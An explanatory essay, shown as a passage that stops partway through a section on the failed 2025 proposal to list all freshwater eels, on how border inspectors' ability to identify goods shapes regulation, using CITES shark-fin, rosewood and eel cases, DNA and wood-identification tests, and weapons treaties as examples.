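# How inspectors' ability to identify goods limits regulation, from wildlife trade and DNA orders to AI chips and models

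## What an inspector has to decide, and how rules are made checkable

Governments restrict trade in protected animals, weapons materials, dangerous pathogens and, more recently, the fastest computer chips for artificial intelligence. They enforce much of this law by inspection, in which an official examines an item or its accompanying papers and decides whether a rule covers it. This depends on the official being able to tell regulated items from unregulated ones. A live tiger is easy to identify, but in many trades forbidden and lawful items look the same and differ in ancestry, place of origin or what the buyer intends to do with them.

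Take one officer and one box. A wildlife inspector at an American airport has in front of her a carton of live reef fish, which the importer has declared as tropical fish for marine aquariums. Most such fish need no permit. The humphead wrasse does, because it is on Appendix II of CITES, the 1973 convention that controls international trade in listed species through permits. (Appendix II holds species whose trade needs an export permit; Appendix I holds those whose commercial trade the convention generally bans.)

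In this case, the law depends on the fish's species. Species is the regulated property here, meaning the fact about an item (its species, origin, danger or use) that determines its legal status. The officer cannot see the species directly, so she relies on checkable features, which are things an inspector can observe or measure, such as colours, the shape of a fin and the name on an invoice. When these features do not reliably indicate the regulated property, the trade contains look-alikes, which are unregulated items that an inspector cannot tell from regulated ones in the form in which they are traded.

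Tlusty, Cawthorn and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time automated species level detection of trade document systems*, found a real case like the carton when they ran software over nearly 20,000 American import invoices. One invoice included five humphead wrasse. The exporter had given the scientific names of the other fish but not of these five, and the papers included no declaration or permit for them. The researchers interpret this as deliberate but acknowledge that it is a single case. Their wider counts are still suggestive. The humphead wrasse is the only one of the seven species in the genus *Cheilinus* that CITES lists. Invoices from 2011 covered 2,004 live fish of the genus; exporters identified 4 as humphead wrasse and gave only the genus name for 774. The official American and CITES databases recorded no humphead wrasse that year.

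### The steps of a check

A check starts with documents. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Wildlife Inspection Policy and Procedures*, the importer files a declaration with invoices, waybills and any permits, and officers review these for authenticity and consistency. Goods also carry a customs code. The World Customs Organization's Harmonized System has about 5,000 six-digit groups for all traded goods, and few of them identify a species. American wildlife declarations use separate codes, but these rarely identify the species either. In 2011, according to Tlusty and colleagues, only 8.1% of imported marine aquarium fish entered under a code for their species, while the invoices named 1,798 species.

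Checking the documents is the cheap part of inspecting a shipment. GAO's *Wildlife Protection* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, put the funding of the federal wildlife inspection programme at about $5.1 million in fiscal 1993, for some 77,000 shipments a year, or roughly $66 a shipment, including physical inspections. The programme then had 74 inspectors. By 2021 it had 123, who handled 157,752 declared shipments, nearly 1,300 each.

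Next, somebody decides which boxes to open. American wildlife officers use their discretion, based on the kind and origin of the wildlife, the documents, and any intelligence or alerts. The general customs agency, US Customs and Border Protection, selects shipments in a similar way on a far larger scale. *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino 2026), testimony by the agency's acting head of field operations, describes a targeting system that uses advance electronic data to pick out high-risk shipments before they arrive. GAO noted in January 2026 that the agency aims to inspect all the commercial vehicles and containers it has designated high-risk, so the designation strongly affects what gets inspected. In the European Union, the European Court of Auditors found that member states treat risk signals differently and that some do not put every declaration through automated risk analysis.

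Scanning lets officers check more cargo but does not replace this step. In fiscal 2025 the American agency scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles with large X-ray and gamma-ray systems. A scan can reveal an anomaly, such as a bundle of drugs among decorative goods, but an officer cannot use it to determine which of two wrasse species is in a bag.

Good official figures for the share of goods that officers check are scarce. The US government does not disclose how often it holds a shipment, according to Szakonyi (2026), in *Hold up*, and the European Union (2026) says only that customs authorities physically inspect "a small fraction" of containers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* cites a European Commission report of July 2026 on one class of check, whether imports meet EU product rules. Customs made 387,588 such checks in 2025 among nearly six billion imported items,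 or 65 per million (about one item in 15,000). The rate was 203 per million in 2022; the number of checks rose between those years, but imports quadrupled. These figures indicate only the order of magnitude, because they exclude checks for drugs or unpaid duty and may include some checks that covered only the documents.

Inspectors open so little because inspections are slow and expensive, and much of the burden falls on the owner of the goods. Szakonyi describes a case in which federal officials inspected one container belonging to Saverglass, a glass importer. The inspection took 17 days and held up nine other containers on the same bill of lading. Saverglass was charged nearly $45,000 for the release of all ten, an amount it disputes. Traders rely on such delays being rare. About 95% of EU import declarations clear within an hour, according to the European Commission.

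Once the box is open, the officer compares the contents with the papers. This is quick when the goods are distinctive but takes training when they are not. When Congress considered moving wildlife inspection to the customs service in the 1990s, some people GAO interviewed objected that customs inspectors could not identify wildlife. Trained inspectors are scarce. A retired agent told a House panel he had heard that one wildlife inspector covers mail, sea cargo, air cargo and passengers at the Port of Seattle (E&E News, *Ex-special agent urges more resources against illegal wildlife trade*).

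An officer who cannot identify a specimen by eye can send it to a laboratory. In fiscal 2018, the U.S. National Fish and Wildlife Forensics Laboratory examined 2,385 pieces of evidence and 3,115 photographs for species identification, while the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service inspected more than 190,000 declared shipments. Even if every piece of evidence had come from a different shipment, that would be about one shipment in 80, and the laboratory also serves criminal investigators. Testing also takes time, and live fish may not survive the delay.

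An officer who has correctly identified the goods still has to decide whether the shipment is legal. A humphead wrasse, for example, is lawful with a valid permit. When an officer doubts a foreign permit, headquarters can ask the exporting country about it. If no answer comes within 30 days, the officer should act on the information available. Even a "cleared" stamp does not certify that a shipment was legal, and investigators may come back to it later.

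### How much a border check catches

Two numbers describe the quality of a test. Its sensitivity is the share of regulated items that it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of unregulated items that it correctly passes. A regulated item that passes as unregulated is a miss; an unregulated item that the officer flags as regulated is a false alarm. If officers choose boxes at random, then

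*share of illegal consignments caught = share of consignments opened × sensitivity.*

Suppose that 10,000 consignments arrive, 1% of them (100) are illegal, and officers open 2% (200) at random. On average, 2 of the opened consignments are illegal and 198 are lawful. If the officers' test has a sensitivity of 95%, they catch an average of 1.9 of the illegal ones. If its specificity is 98%, they also wrongly flag 2% of the lawful ones, or about 4. Only about 32% of these roughly 6 flags are correct, even though the test is good.

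The table varies the example. All its numbers are invented.

| Situation | Illegal consignments caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 opened at random, sensitivity 95%, specificity 98% | 1.9 | 4.0 | 32% |
| 400 opened at random, same test | 3.8 | 7.9 | 32% |
| 200 opened after targeting, 20 of them illegal, same test | 19 | 3.6 | 84% |
| 200 opened at random, look-alikes common: sensitivity 50%, specificity 60% | 1.0 | 79 | 1% |

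In the first row, nearly all the misses are in boxes that nobody opened. A perfect test would raise the catch only from 1.9 to 2. So when officers open few boxes and choose them blindly, better selection raises the catch a lot, while better identification adds almost nothing. The last column shows the harm that look-alikes do. An officer who must hold 79 lawful consignments to stop one illegal one, at costs similar to those of Saverglass, has good reason to stop flagging. Look-alikes also make targeting harder, because it depends on some feature in the papers that separates suspicious boxes from innocent ones.

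The limited real figures available are consistent with this picture. In 1994 the Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that it detected less than 10% of violations in declared wildlife shipments and a much lower share in undeclared ones. GAO reported this estimate but thought it impossible to determine the full extent of the illegal trade. Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union* reports that 53% of the product checks in the EU in 2025 led customs to suspend an item's entry, and that 28% of the suspensions ended in refusal. The 28% is close to the 32% in the invented example, though a suspension that ends in release is not always a false alarm.

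Customs refused 9.7 of every million items, down from the 13 per million that the European Commission's *Stronger customs controls and cooperation on product compliance needed* (2025) reported for 2024. If just 1% of imports broke the rules, customs would have refused about one offending item in a thousand. The share of imports that break the rules may be far higher. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) describes a special operation in which officials checked 20,000 toys and small electronics and found more than half of them non-compliant. Of those sent to a laboratory, 84% proved dangerous. When so many items break the rules, false alarms hardly matter, and the number of checks limits how many offending items are caught. Skill or effort must also differ between member states, because the best-performing ones found non-compliant products at 384 times the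 rate of the worst.

Because opening consignments is so expensive, an alternative is to check the papers, which software can do for every consignment. Canada's border agency tried the invoice-reading system of Tlusty and colleagues on 70 past transactions. Seventeen involved CITES species, and officers had originally released 13 of these in error. With the software, 15 of the 17 went to the wildlife authority or back for more information. The agency had picked the transactions by hand, with known errors among them, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate of its ordinary error rate. The system also relies on exporters to write down what they ship. It can flag an entry such as "*Cheilinus* sp." as suspiciously vague, but someone has to look at the fish to identify the species.

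### Five ways to make a rule checkable

Lawmakers can also change the rule so that it depends on something the inspector can already observe. There are five main ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

Rule-makers can widen the rule to cover look-alikes, so that officers don't have to tell them apart from the protected species. CITES allows this, and lists some species because they resemble others it lists. But widening a rule burdens lawful trade. If CITES had listed the humphead wrasse's whole genus, all 2,004 fish on the 2011 invoices would have needed permits. Exporters had named only 4 of them as humphead wrasse, though an unknown number of the 774 without a species name may also have been. Many listings don't cover the whole genus. Tlusty and colleagues counted 126 listed mammal species (14% of listed mammals) and 131 listed bird species (9% of listed birds) in genera that CITES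 covers only in part.

Regulators can also do the opposite and narrow the rule to what an officer can recognise. An adult humphead wrasse has a large bulge on its forehead that a young one lacks. A rule covering only fish with the bulge, which no government has proposed, would be easy to apply but would leave out the small fish that best suit an aquarium. Trade tends to move into such gaps because dealers learn which forms of a product the rule doesn't cover.

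Lawmakers can require a mark or a document, so that officers can check for it instead of identifying the goods. Sometimes officers have no other way to tell which rule applies. The banteng, a wild ox, is an endangered species under American law, but hunters may import animals from Australia's hybrid population without an endangered-species permit if they bring a copy of the Australian hunting permit. A hide by itself may not show which population it came from. People can, however, forge documents or reuse genuine ones. American officers stamp each CITES document "CANCELED" after use, which deals with reuse at their own ports, but to check a doubtful foreign permit they need an answer from abroad.

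A proxy threshold is a limit on something measurable that stands in for a property that is hard to observe. American export rules for AI chips, for example, limit rated performance as a proxy for what a chip could help its owner do. A threshold is easy to apply and treats everyone alike, but manufacturers can redesign a product to fit just under it. The EU used a simpler threshold when it exempted parcels worth less than €150 from customs duty. Consignments up to that value made up 91% of EU imports in 2025. Much of that was cheap online retail, and the figure does not prove that sellers split or undervalued their parcels, but they had a strong incentive to stay below the limit when they could. In July 2026 the EU replaced the exemption with a duty of €3 an item.

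Finally, a government can move the check to the maker or supplier, who often already knows what an inspector would have to find out. For online sales, the EU's customs reform is due to make platforms and sellers the official importers, responsible for the goods, instead of carriers and individual buyers. The state then has far fewer parties to supervise, but it depends on their cooperation, and the check fails if a supplier is dishonest, careless or out of legal reach.

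### Rules that turn on purpose

The hardest property to check is purpose, because it need not leave any trace in the object. Two arms treaties deal with it differently.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines lists with a general ban. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, and states' duties to declare chemicals and admit inspectors depend heavily on those lists. The ban is broader and treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and keeps types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules. A waterworks may hold tonnes of it, but a shell filled with it is a chemical weapon. The lists give inspectors specific chemicals to measure, and the purpose test prevents states from evading the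 treaty by using a substance that nobody thought to list.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies only on the purpose test. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it contains no list of agents and no formal inspection procedure. An anthrax culture in a vaccine laboratory can be identical to one in a weapons laboratory. An inspector, if the treaty provided for one, would have to judge by the quantity, the equipment nearby, and whether the records match the explanation.

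*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any member state, both routinely and after an allegation. Under the biological convention, states rely on consultation and voluntary exchange of information, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The lists are at most part of the reason for this difference, because the lack of inspectors was partly a political choice. The United States, for example, rejected a proposed verification method because it feared that the method would expose proprietary information. Inspection did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons, but it helped establish the violation, and the organisation suspended some of Syria's rights.

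### Enforcement without inspection at the border

The Soviet case also supports an objection to the idea that regulation depends on what inspectors can identify. People who had worked in that programme revealed it, not inspectors. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed a violation afterwards. Most people who will never meet an auditor still obey tax law. On this view, rules work through informants, records that are hard to falsify, and penalties heavy enough to deter, and what an officer can see in a box matters little.

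Wildlife enforcement offers some support. In fiscal 2018, the Fish and Wildlife Service conducted almost 9,900 investigations, which led to $6.6 million in fines, $3.8 million in civil penalties and 57 years of prison sentences. In fiscal 2022, its investigations led to $11.5 million in criminal penalties. Investigators can follow payments and messages across many shipments, and one conviction may end a trade from which border checks would have caught only one or two shipments.

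A large enough penalty can in principle make up for a low chance of being caught. At the 1.9% chance in the invented example, a trader who cares only about expected profit would be deterred only by a fine of roughly fifty times the gain. Penalties in 1994 were far smaller. GAO found that many of the violations wildlife inspectors detected led only to the loss of the goods, and officials at the inspectors' own agency said this did little to encourage compliance.

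An investigation still requires identification, since a prosecutor has to prove that the fish was a humphead wrasse. But a laboratory has to identify the goods only once per case and has months to do it, while a port has to identify the contents of thousands of boxes a week. This difference helps most where a good test exists but is slow or expensive. It helps much less where no test exists, or where the records come from the people with something to hide. Fins, eels, ivory, DNA orders, edited crops and AI chips differ on these points, so they are useful cases for testing the objection.

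## Shark fins and rosewood, regulated together with their look-alikes

CITES applies to parts of animals and plants as well as to whole ones. Article I of the treaty counts any "readily recognizable" part or derivative as a specimen, such as a dried shark fin or a rosewood board, but it doesn't define "readily recognizable". Governments interpreted the phrase differently, so one country could regulate goods that another did not.

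The CITES parties agreed in *Resolution Conf. 9.6 (Rev. CoP16)* that a part counts as readily recognizable if a document, the packaging, a mark, a label or any other circumstance makes it appear to come from a listed species. *Identifying Listed Species in Trade*, a paper from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the example of a cosmetic that contains sturgeon caviar. An officer may be unable to detect the sturgeon, but the product falls under the treaty because its label mentions caviar.

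This works well against traders who label their goods truthfully, but it does little to stop those who invoice a sack of fins as "dried seafood". The parties agreed that coral sand and small coral fragments fall outside the treaty, because nobody can readily determine which species or genus they came from.

### The look-alike clause

For goods that an officer can recognise only roughly, CITES has another tool. Article II.2(a) covers species that trade may come to threaten, and Article II.2(b) lets the parties add other species to Appendix II when they must regulate those too in order to control trade in the first group. CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* contains the working test, in Annex 2b. A species qualifies if it meets either of two criteria:

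- **Criterion A:** in the form in which people trade them, its specimens resemble those of a listed species, so that enforcement officers "are unlikely to be able to distinguish between them".
- **Criterion B:** there are other compelling reasons to include it, to ensure effective control of trade in species already listed.

The test compares species in the form in which they are traded, so two sharks that any fisherman can tell apart on the dock may be look-alikes once someone has cut off and dried their fins. It also depends on what officers, rather than taxonomists, can distinguish. According to CITES (2023), anyone proposing a listing should explain whether an "informed non-expert" could reasonably be expected to make a firm identification. Article II.2(b) of the treaty mentions only look-alikes of Appendix II species, but in the resolution the parties agreed to apply it to look-alikes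 of Appendix I species as well.

FAO notes that all Appendix II species are subject to the same requirements, whatever the reason for listing them. Exporting a look-alike species therefore requires a permit even if the species is abundant. Before issuing the permit, the exporting government must find that the trade does not harm the wild population and that the goods were legally obtained.

In 2002 the parties adopted a proposal to list the whole seahorse genus, *Hippocampus*. Of the 32 species in the proposal, 6 qualified on their own and 26 were included under the look-alike clause. Officers can easily recognise a dried seahorse, and nothing else in trade resembles one, so after the listing they could tell that a permit was required without identifying the species. Some FAO members worried that wide use of the clause would hurt fishing communities for little benefit and discourage alternatives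 such as labelling schemes. Governments have sometimes declined to use the clause, as they did for eels in 2025.

### Listing the requiem sharks

The parties also applied the clause to the much bigger trade in sharks. They had first listed twelve species one at a time between 2001 and 2016, including the whale shark, the great white, three large hammerheads, the oceanic whitetip and the silky shark. By 2016, Appendix II covered about a quarter of the fin trade. The rest was unregulated, and much of it came from the requiem sharks (Carcharhinidae), a large family that includes the blue, bull and blacktip sharks.

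In 2022 Panama and fourteen co-sponsors proposed listing the entire requiem shark family. The family has 56 species, according to their proposal in CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2022). Two of them, the silky and the oceanic whitetip, were already listed. The sponsors argued that 19 more qualified on their own because all were endangered or critically endangered, partly because of trade. They proposed the remaining 35 as look-alikes.

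The sponsors supported this with a matrix of fins. Sharks have several kinds of fin, which traders sell separately. If the parties listed the 19 species, nearly every member of the family would resemble a listed species in at least one kind of fin. The exceptions were the daggernose and the whitenose shark, which were themselves among the 19. The meat of all the species looks alike, and some requiem fins resemble those of the listed hammerheads. The sponsors also argued that smugglers were hiding small quantities of listed fins among large quantities of unlisted ones, and that this would get harder if nearly every shipment needed a permit.

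Estimates differ on how much of the fin trade the listing covers. The proposal put the family's share at up to 85.5%, while *Integrating portable qPCR and image recognition to combat illegal trade in sharks and rays* (Cardeñosa, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 68%. Neither figure can be added to the quarter of the trade that was already regulated, because that would count the silky shark twice. If the lower estimate is right, and hammerheads supply another tenth or so, around three-quarters or more of the trade now needs permits.

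An FAO expert panel thought this went too far. Its *Expert Panel Summary CoP 19 Proposal 37* found that only 3 of the 19 lead species met the criteria, 12 did not, and 4 had insufficient data. For nine species, the panel found no evidence that international trade affected them. It called the long list of look-alikes "insufficiently justified" and warned that the extra work would weaken controls on the species that deserved them.

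Much of the dispute was about the blue shark, the family's most traded species, which conservation scientists do not class as threatened. Fishery managers and market authorities told the panel that blue shark fins are easy to distinguish. If they are right, the family listing falls most heavily on a species whose fins officers could have learned to recognise. Panama replied that governments should not rely mainly on identification material from the industry. The treaty's secretariat provisionally found limited evidence on whether the family's fins were look-alikes but accepted that the meat probably qualified. That may be enough for criterion A, because people also trade these sharks as meat.

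The panel also said blue sharks probably make up around 90% of the fin market. That estimate is hard to reconcile with DNA surveys in Hong Kong, where hammerheads alone account for 8 to 12% of samples and several other species are common.

Japan tried and failed to remove 35 species from the proposal, according to the campaign group Shark Stewards' *Over 100 Species of Sharks and Rays Protected at CITES* (2022). The full listing then passed by 88 votes to 29, with 17 abstentions, as Down To Earth's *CITES* (2022) reported. That was 75% of the votes cast, above the two-thirds a listing needs.

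### Identifying a fin by eye and by DNA

Officers start with illustrated guides, which work best for large, unprocessed fins, especially the first dorsal (the main fin on the back) and, for some species, the pectorals. The guides work poorly for lower tail fins and small fins, and hardly at all once a processor has removed the skin.

Panama submitted the *New Identification Guide in Support of Proposals 37, 38 and 40* (2022) to that year's CITES conference. The guide concludes that people can identify all the proposed species when fishermen land them whole. Later in the trade, people can identify most of the fins by eye only to the family level, and meat needs a genetic test. The guide presents this as an argument for listing whole families, since the rule would then match what customs officers can see.

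Listing the look-alikes lets the officer tell that a sack of requiem shark fins needs a permit, but she still can't tell by eye whether the fins come from the species named on the permit. A dishonest exporter could get a permit for blue shark and ship dusky shark under it. The listing has moved the job of identifying species from the port to the landing site, where it is easier but many exporting countries have little capacity to do it.

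DNA tests can close this gap if they are fast enough. Hong Kong and the United States, for example, can hold a shipment for only 24 hours without grounds for suspicion, and one shipment may contain hundreds of kilograms of fins. Two tests were designed for these conditions. The first, from *Multiplex real-time PCR assay to detect illegal trade of CITES-listed shark species* (Cardeñosa, Quinlan and colleagues, 2018), uses short pieces of DNA that bind only to the DNA of particular listed sharks. If one of those sharks is present, the reaction copies its DNA and the sample glows. The second, by Cardeñosa, Luo and colleagues (2025), copies the same short stretch of DNA from any shark or ray and then heats it. The two strands separate at temperatures that depend on the sequence, and image-recognition software compares the resulting melting curve with those of known species.

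| | 2018 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9 of the 12 sharks then listed | 55 species of sharks and rays, 38 of them listed |
| Result | Usually only "listed" or "not listed" | Name of the species |
| Time | Under 4 hours for 95 samples | About 2 hours |
| Cost per sample | $0.94 | $1.50 |
| Errors in the laboratory | No false alarms | 1 of 129 readable samples misidentified |

The 2018 team took their equipment to Hong Kong inspection sites three times, where they tested a load of small fins, an undeclared shipment of dried seafood and a container of large fins. The test flagged 24 fins from listed species, and DNA sequencing confirmed all of them. The test missed four others, which gives it a sensitivity of about 86%. Sequencing also failed on three of those four, which were identified with visual guides instead. Visual inspection can therefore catch fins that a DNA test misses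 when the DNA is in poor condition.

Sampling also limits these tests. If 1% of the fins in a shipment are from listed species, a random sample of 95 fins has about a 60% chance of including at least one of them.

The 2025 test achieved the almost perfect accuracy shown in the table under favourable laboratory conditions. Of the 669 samples its developers used, 560 were tissue preserved in alcohol and only 43 were dried fins. The accuracy figure also excludes the 16.5% of reactions that were too weak to read. The software correctly identified two old dried fins and two fibres from a bowl of shark fin soup, but with confidence scores between 0.50 and 0.89, below the 0.90 that the developers require. Nor does the test cover every species in the trade. *Small sharks, big problems* (Cardeñosa, Babcock and colleagues, 2024) found at least 106 species in the Hong Kong fin market, nearly twice as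 many as the test can identify.

The test is particularly unreliable at separating two close relatives, the oceanic whitetip and the dusky shark, whose DNA differs at only four positions in the stretch tested. In a trial with ten samples of the two species, the software mistook one oceanic whitetip for a dusky shark and one dusky shark for an oceanic whitetip, both with confidence above 0.90. Such errors mattered little while both species were on Appendix II, but at the end of 2025 the parties moved the oceanic whitetip to Appendix I, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025) reported. Commercial trade in the oceanic whitetip is now generally banned, while trade in the dusky shark is lawful with a permit, so officers again have to pick a single species out of the requiem family, a task the family listing had made unnecessary.

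### Did listing reduce the illegal fin trade?

The best evidence comes from the shops of Hong Kong, the world's largest fin market. In *International trade regulations take a limited bite out of the shark fin trade*, Cardeñosa, Babcock and colleagues (2025) tracked the five species that the parties listed in 2013: three hammerheads, the oceanic whitetip and the porbeagle. The survey ran from February 2014 to December 2021, so it includes a short period before the listings took effect in November 2014.

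The researchers bought bags of fin trimmings, the scraps that processors cut off and sell cheaply for cooking. In each round, they drew vendors at random from a list of about 300 and visited them in order until they had bought two bags from each of ten. They took ten pieces from each bag and used DNA to identify the species, identifying 16,222 pieces in all. Vendors sell their stock within about a year, so the trimmings indicate what Hong Kong had recently imported.

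Of these five species, only the porbeagle became rare, disappearing from the samples after 2015. The other four remained about as common as before, though they would have become rare too if the listings had worked and countries had reported their exports properly. Hammerheads made up 8 to 12% of the trimmings every year, but the hammerhead imports that governments reported to CITES were typically under 1% of all fin imports. Exporting a listed species without reporting it is illegal, so most of this trade must have been illegal.

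The paper puts the oceanic whitetip's share of the trimmings at about 70 times its share of reported imports (0.7% against 0.01%). Its tonnages suggest a smaller gap. Reported whitetip imports were 30.6 tons over seven years, in a market that imported between 2,000 and 6,000 tons of fins a year. That is about 0.1%, which would make the ratio closer to seven. Either way, far more whitetip fins reached the market than governments reported.

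Large fins yield more trimmings, so hammerheads may be overrepresented in the sample. The paper's defence is that the sample was large and randomly selected, but a large sample does not remove this kind of bias. Still, the bias would have to be around tenfold to explain the discrepancy for hammerheads, and a constant bias could not hide a fall over time.

The quantity of illegal fins probably fell, because the four species kept a steady share of the market while Hong Kong's total imports shrank from about 6,000 tons in 2015 to about 2,000 in 2021. But trade in unlisted species also fell, so there is little reason to credit the listings with the decline.

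Better identification at the port would have helped, but many exporting governments were evidently not running the permit system at all. Of the 90 countries and territories that exported fins to Hong Kong, 73 never reported any trade in the five species. Some had no such fins to report, but Hong Kong had seized shipments from 21 of the 73 for lack of permits. Those seizures also show that its officers could recognise at least some listed fins. Genetic tracing of scalloped hammerheads found fins from six populations, although governments had reported trade from the ranges of only three.

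The porbeagle fits this explanation. A few countries with well-run fisheries, including the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, caught most porbeagles, and these countries may have enforced the listing. The paper acknowledges that the species may also have become too scarce in some oceans to appear in the samples.

The survey ended before the requiem listing, so it can't show whether regulating the look-alikes worked. There is little later data. Ramanan, Quek and colleagues (*In Troubled Waters*, 2025) tested the DNA of 300 processed fins from Singapore that nobody could identify by eye. The 12 species they identified, and one genus they could not narrow down further, were all on Appendix II. An inspector who assumed that any such fin needed a permit would have been right about every fin the DNA tests identified.

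According to *Global trade responses to shark finning regulations*, nobody has yet measured the effect of CITES listings on worldwide shark trade. A firm estimate may be hard to get. Economists often estimate a law's effect by comparing countries that adopted it with countries that had not yet done so, but a CITES listing applies to all members at once, so there is no such comparison group.

### Rosewood and the line between wood and instruments

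Rosewood is the trade name for timber from the genus *Dalbergia*, which has about 250 to 300 species of tropical trees, shrubs and climbers. Chinese furniture makers buy much of it, and it is also used in guitars, clarinets and oboes. Brazilian rosewood (*Dalbergia nigra*) has been on Appendix I since 1992, and the parties later listed several other species individually. But the leaves and flowers that distinguish the trees are gone by the time a log or board reaches a port, and the wood of different species often looks alike. In 2016 the parties listed all the remaining species on Appendix II, effective January 2017.

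The wider rule helped officers with boards and logs, but it also covered a great deal of harmless trade. Travelling musicians were mostly exempt, because the listing excluded non-commercial shipments of up to 10 kilograms. Commercial sales were not exempt, so a manufacturer needed a permit to sell a guitar abroad even if its only rosewood was a thin fingerboard, and a shop needed one to sell a second-hand clarinet to a foreign customer. Some makers changed materials, including Fender, which replaced rosewood with another wood, pau ferro, on many of its Mexican-made guitars.

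In 2019 the parties exempted finished musical instruments, finished parts and finished accessories. They also exempted other finished products, up to 10 kilograms of listed wood per shipment. Logs, sawn timber and veneer still need permits. The rule now depends partly on the form of the product, which helps inspectors because they can recognise a guitar even though they may not be able to identify the species of wood in its fingerboard. The exemption also gives up little protection, since instruments use only a small part of the rosewood in trade.

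Rules that depend on a product's form can fail when traders can cheaply change the form. The parties had learned this from Siamese rosewood (*Dalbergia cochinchinensis*), which they listed in 2013 with controls only on logs, sawn wood and veneer. Traders could avoid the controls by working the timber slightly and exporting it as rough furniture parts. In 2016 the parties extended the listing to nearly all products. Exempting musical instruments is safer because turning a valuable log into guitars would cost far more than evading the permit would save.

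The exemption does not cover Brazilian rosewood, so a guitar made from it still needs CITES papers. A guitar made from Indian rosewood does not, and because the two woods can be hard to tell apart, the look-alike problem has returned for finished instruments on a smaller scale. Musicians who travel with instruments that need papers can use a special certificate valid for three years. At the 2025 conference, the United Kingdom and others proposed extending its validity to ten years, and the parties referred the question to a working group.

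### Tests for wood

Telling such woods apart takes a specialist or a machine. CITES encourages members to develop techniques including anatomy, near-infrared light, DNA analysis and mass spectrometry, but it acknowledges in its resolution on trees that identification can be complex and that reference materials will be expensive to produce.

Examining the wood's anatomy is the oldest and cheapest of these methods. An examiner cuts a clean surface across the grain and studies the arrangement of pores and other cells, with a hand lens at the port or a microscope in the laboratory. This often identifies the genus but frequently not the species. Knowing the genus is now enough for most rosewood, since the whole genus is listed, but it does not separate Brazilian rosewood from its relatives. The error rate depends heavily on the examiner's training.

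Machine vision applies the same principle to photographs. Ravindran, Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of CITES-listed and other neotropical Meliaceae wood images*, trained software to recognise ten woods of the mahogany family. It classified between 87.4% and 97.5% of images correctly, and was most accurate when identifying only the genus. The images came from reference specimens, so dirty or badly cut timber at a port may give worse results. The figures for mahogany also do not carry over directly to rosewood. Such software can assign an image only to a wood in its training set, which is a serious limitation when a genus has hundreds of species.

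Mass spectrometry identifies wood by its chemistry instead of its structure. In direct analysis in real time (DART), the version that CITES mentions, an analyst holds a sliver of wood in a stream of hot gas. The instrument weighs the molecules that come off, and software compares the pattern with reference samples. The measurement takes seconds and can separate some species that look identical under a microscope, but the machine is expensive and normally stays in a laboratory. Its error rate varies with the species and the quality of the reference collection. An officer would use anatomy or a camera to choose suspicious pieces and send only those for chemical analysis.

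All three methods depend on collections of correctly identified wood, which remain incomplete. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the parties told members at their 2025 conference to prioritize identification material for the most important listed trees and their look-alikes, including look-alikes that need no protection. The secretariat will ask governments which species matter most to them and what information their front-line officers use to identify timber. The treaty's Plants Committee will then decide which trees new databases and tools should cover first.

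## Eels, where governments refused to regulate the look-alikes

CITES regulates requiem sharks and rosewood as whole groups because officers struggle to tell the species apart. Eel species are also hard to tell apart, but in November 2025 the parties voted by a large majority against regulating them as a group.

Of the 17 species of freshwater eel (the genus *Anguilla*) counted in The Jakarta Post's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections* (2025), only the European eel is on Appendix II. The parties agreed to list it in 2007, the listing took effect in 2009, and the European Union banned imports and exports of it in 2010. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes the European eel as critically endangered and the American and Japanese eels as endangered on its Red List of threatened species.

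### From the coast to the farm

Eel farms depend entirely on young eels caught in the wild, according to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025). Fishermen net these transparent "glass" eels, only a few centimetres long, as they reach the coast from the open sea. Much of the catch goes to farms in China, which raise the eels and sell many of them to Japan, often as grilled fillets.

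Glass eels of different species look almost identical, as do their fillets, so an officer needs a DNA test to tell the species apart. When the parties agreed to list the European eel, an officer could use a shipment's country of origin as a guide to its species. Stein, Nijman and colleagues (2025) argue that this no longer works, because eels from several continents now move through a single global market.

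*Eels* (2023) describes a typical smuggling case. In October 2019, French customs officers at Charles de Gaulle Airport arrested two people bound for Kunming, China, with 300,000 live glass eels in their luggage. The eels were packed in bags of water cooled with frozen bottles, weighed 91 kg, and were worth more than €100,000, or about €1,100 a kilogram.

Stein (2019), in *CITES and the Sea*, estimated the illegal trade at 300 million European eels a year, a thousand times the Paris load. Any estimate of a hidden trade is uncertain, and Stein was then at the Sustainable Eel Group, which later campaigned for the wider listing. Official records are also unreliable. A kilogram of glass eels contains about 3,000 fish and a kilogram of grown eels only a few, so a clerk who enters the wrong code for the life stage can greatly distort the count.

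The officers in Paris had little need for a DNA test, because glass eels leaving Europe in a suitcase are almost certainly illegal. The European eel is the only freshwater eel native to Europe, and the EU bans its export. Identification becomes difficult later in the journey, at a transit airport or an Asian port where American and Japanese eels arrive legally. There, smugglers can label European eels as another species or mix them with one.

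### The proposal to list every eel

The EU, Panama and Honduras proposed putting the whole genus on Appendix II, with the listing to take effect after 18 months. On 27 November 2025 a committee of the conference rejected the proposal by 100 votes to 35, with 8 abstentions, and the full conference later confirmed the result, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The proposal needed 90 votes to reach the required two-thirds majority. The ballot was secret, but if all 27 EU member states supported their own proposal, only eight other governments did.

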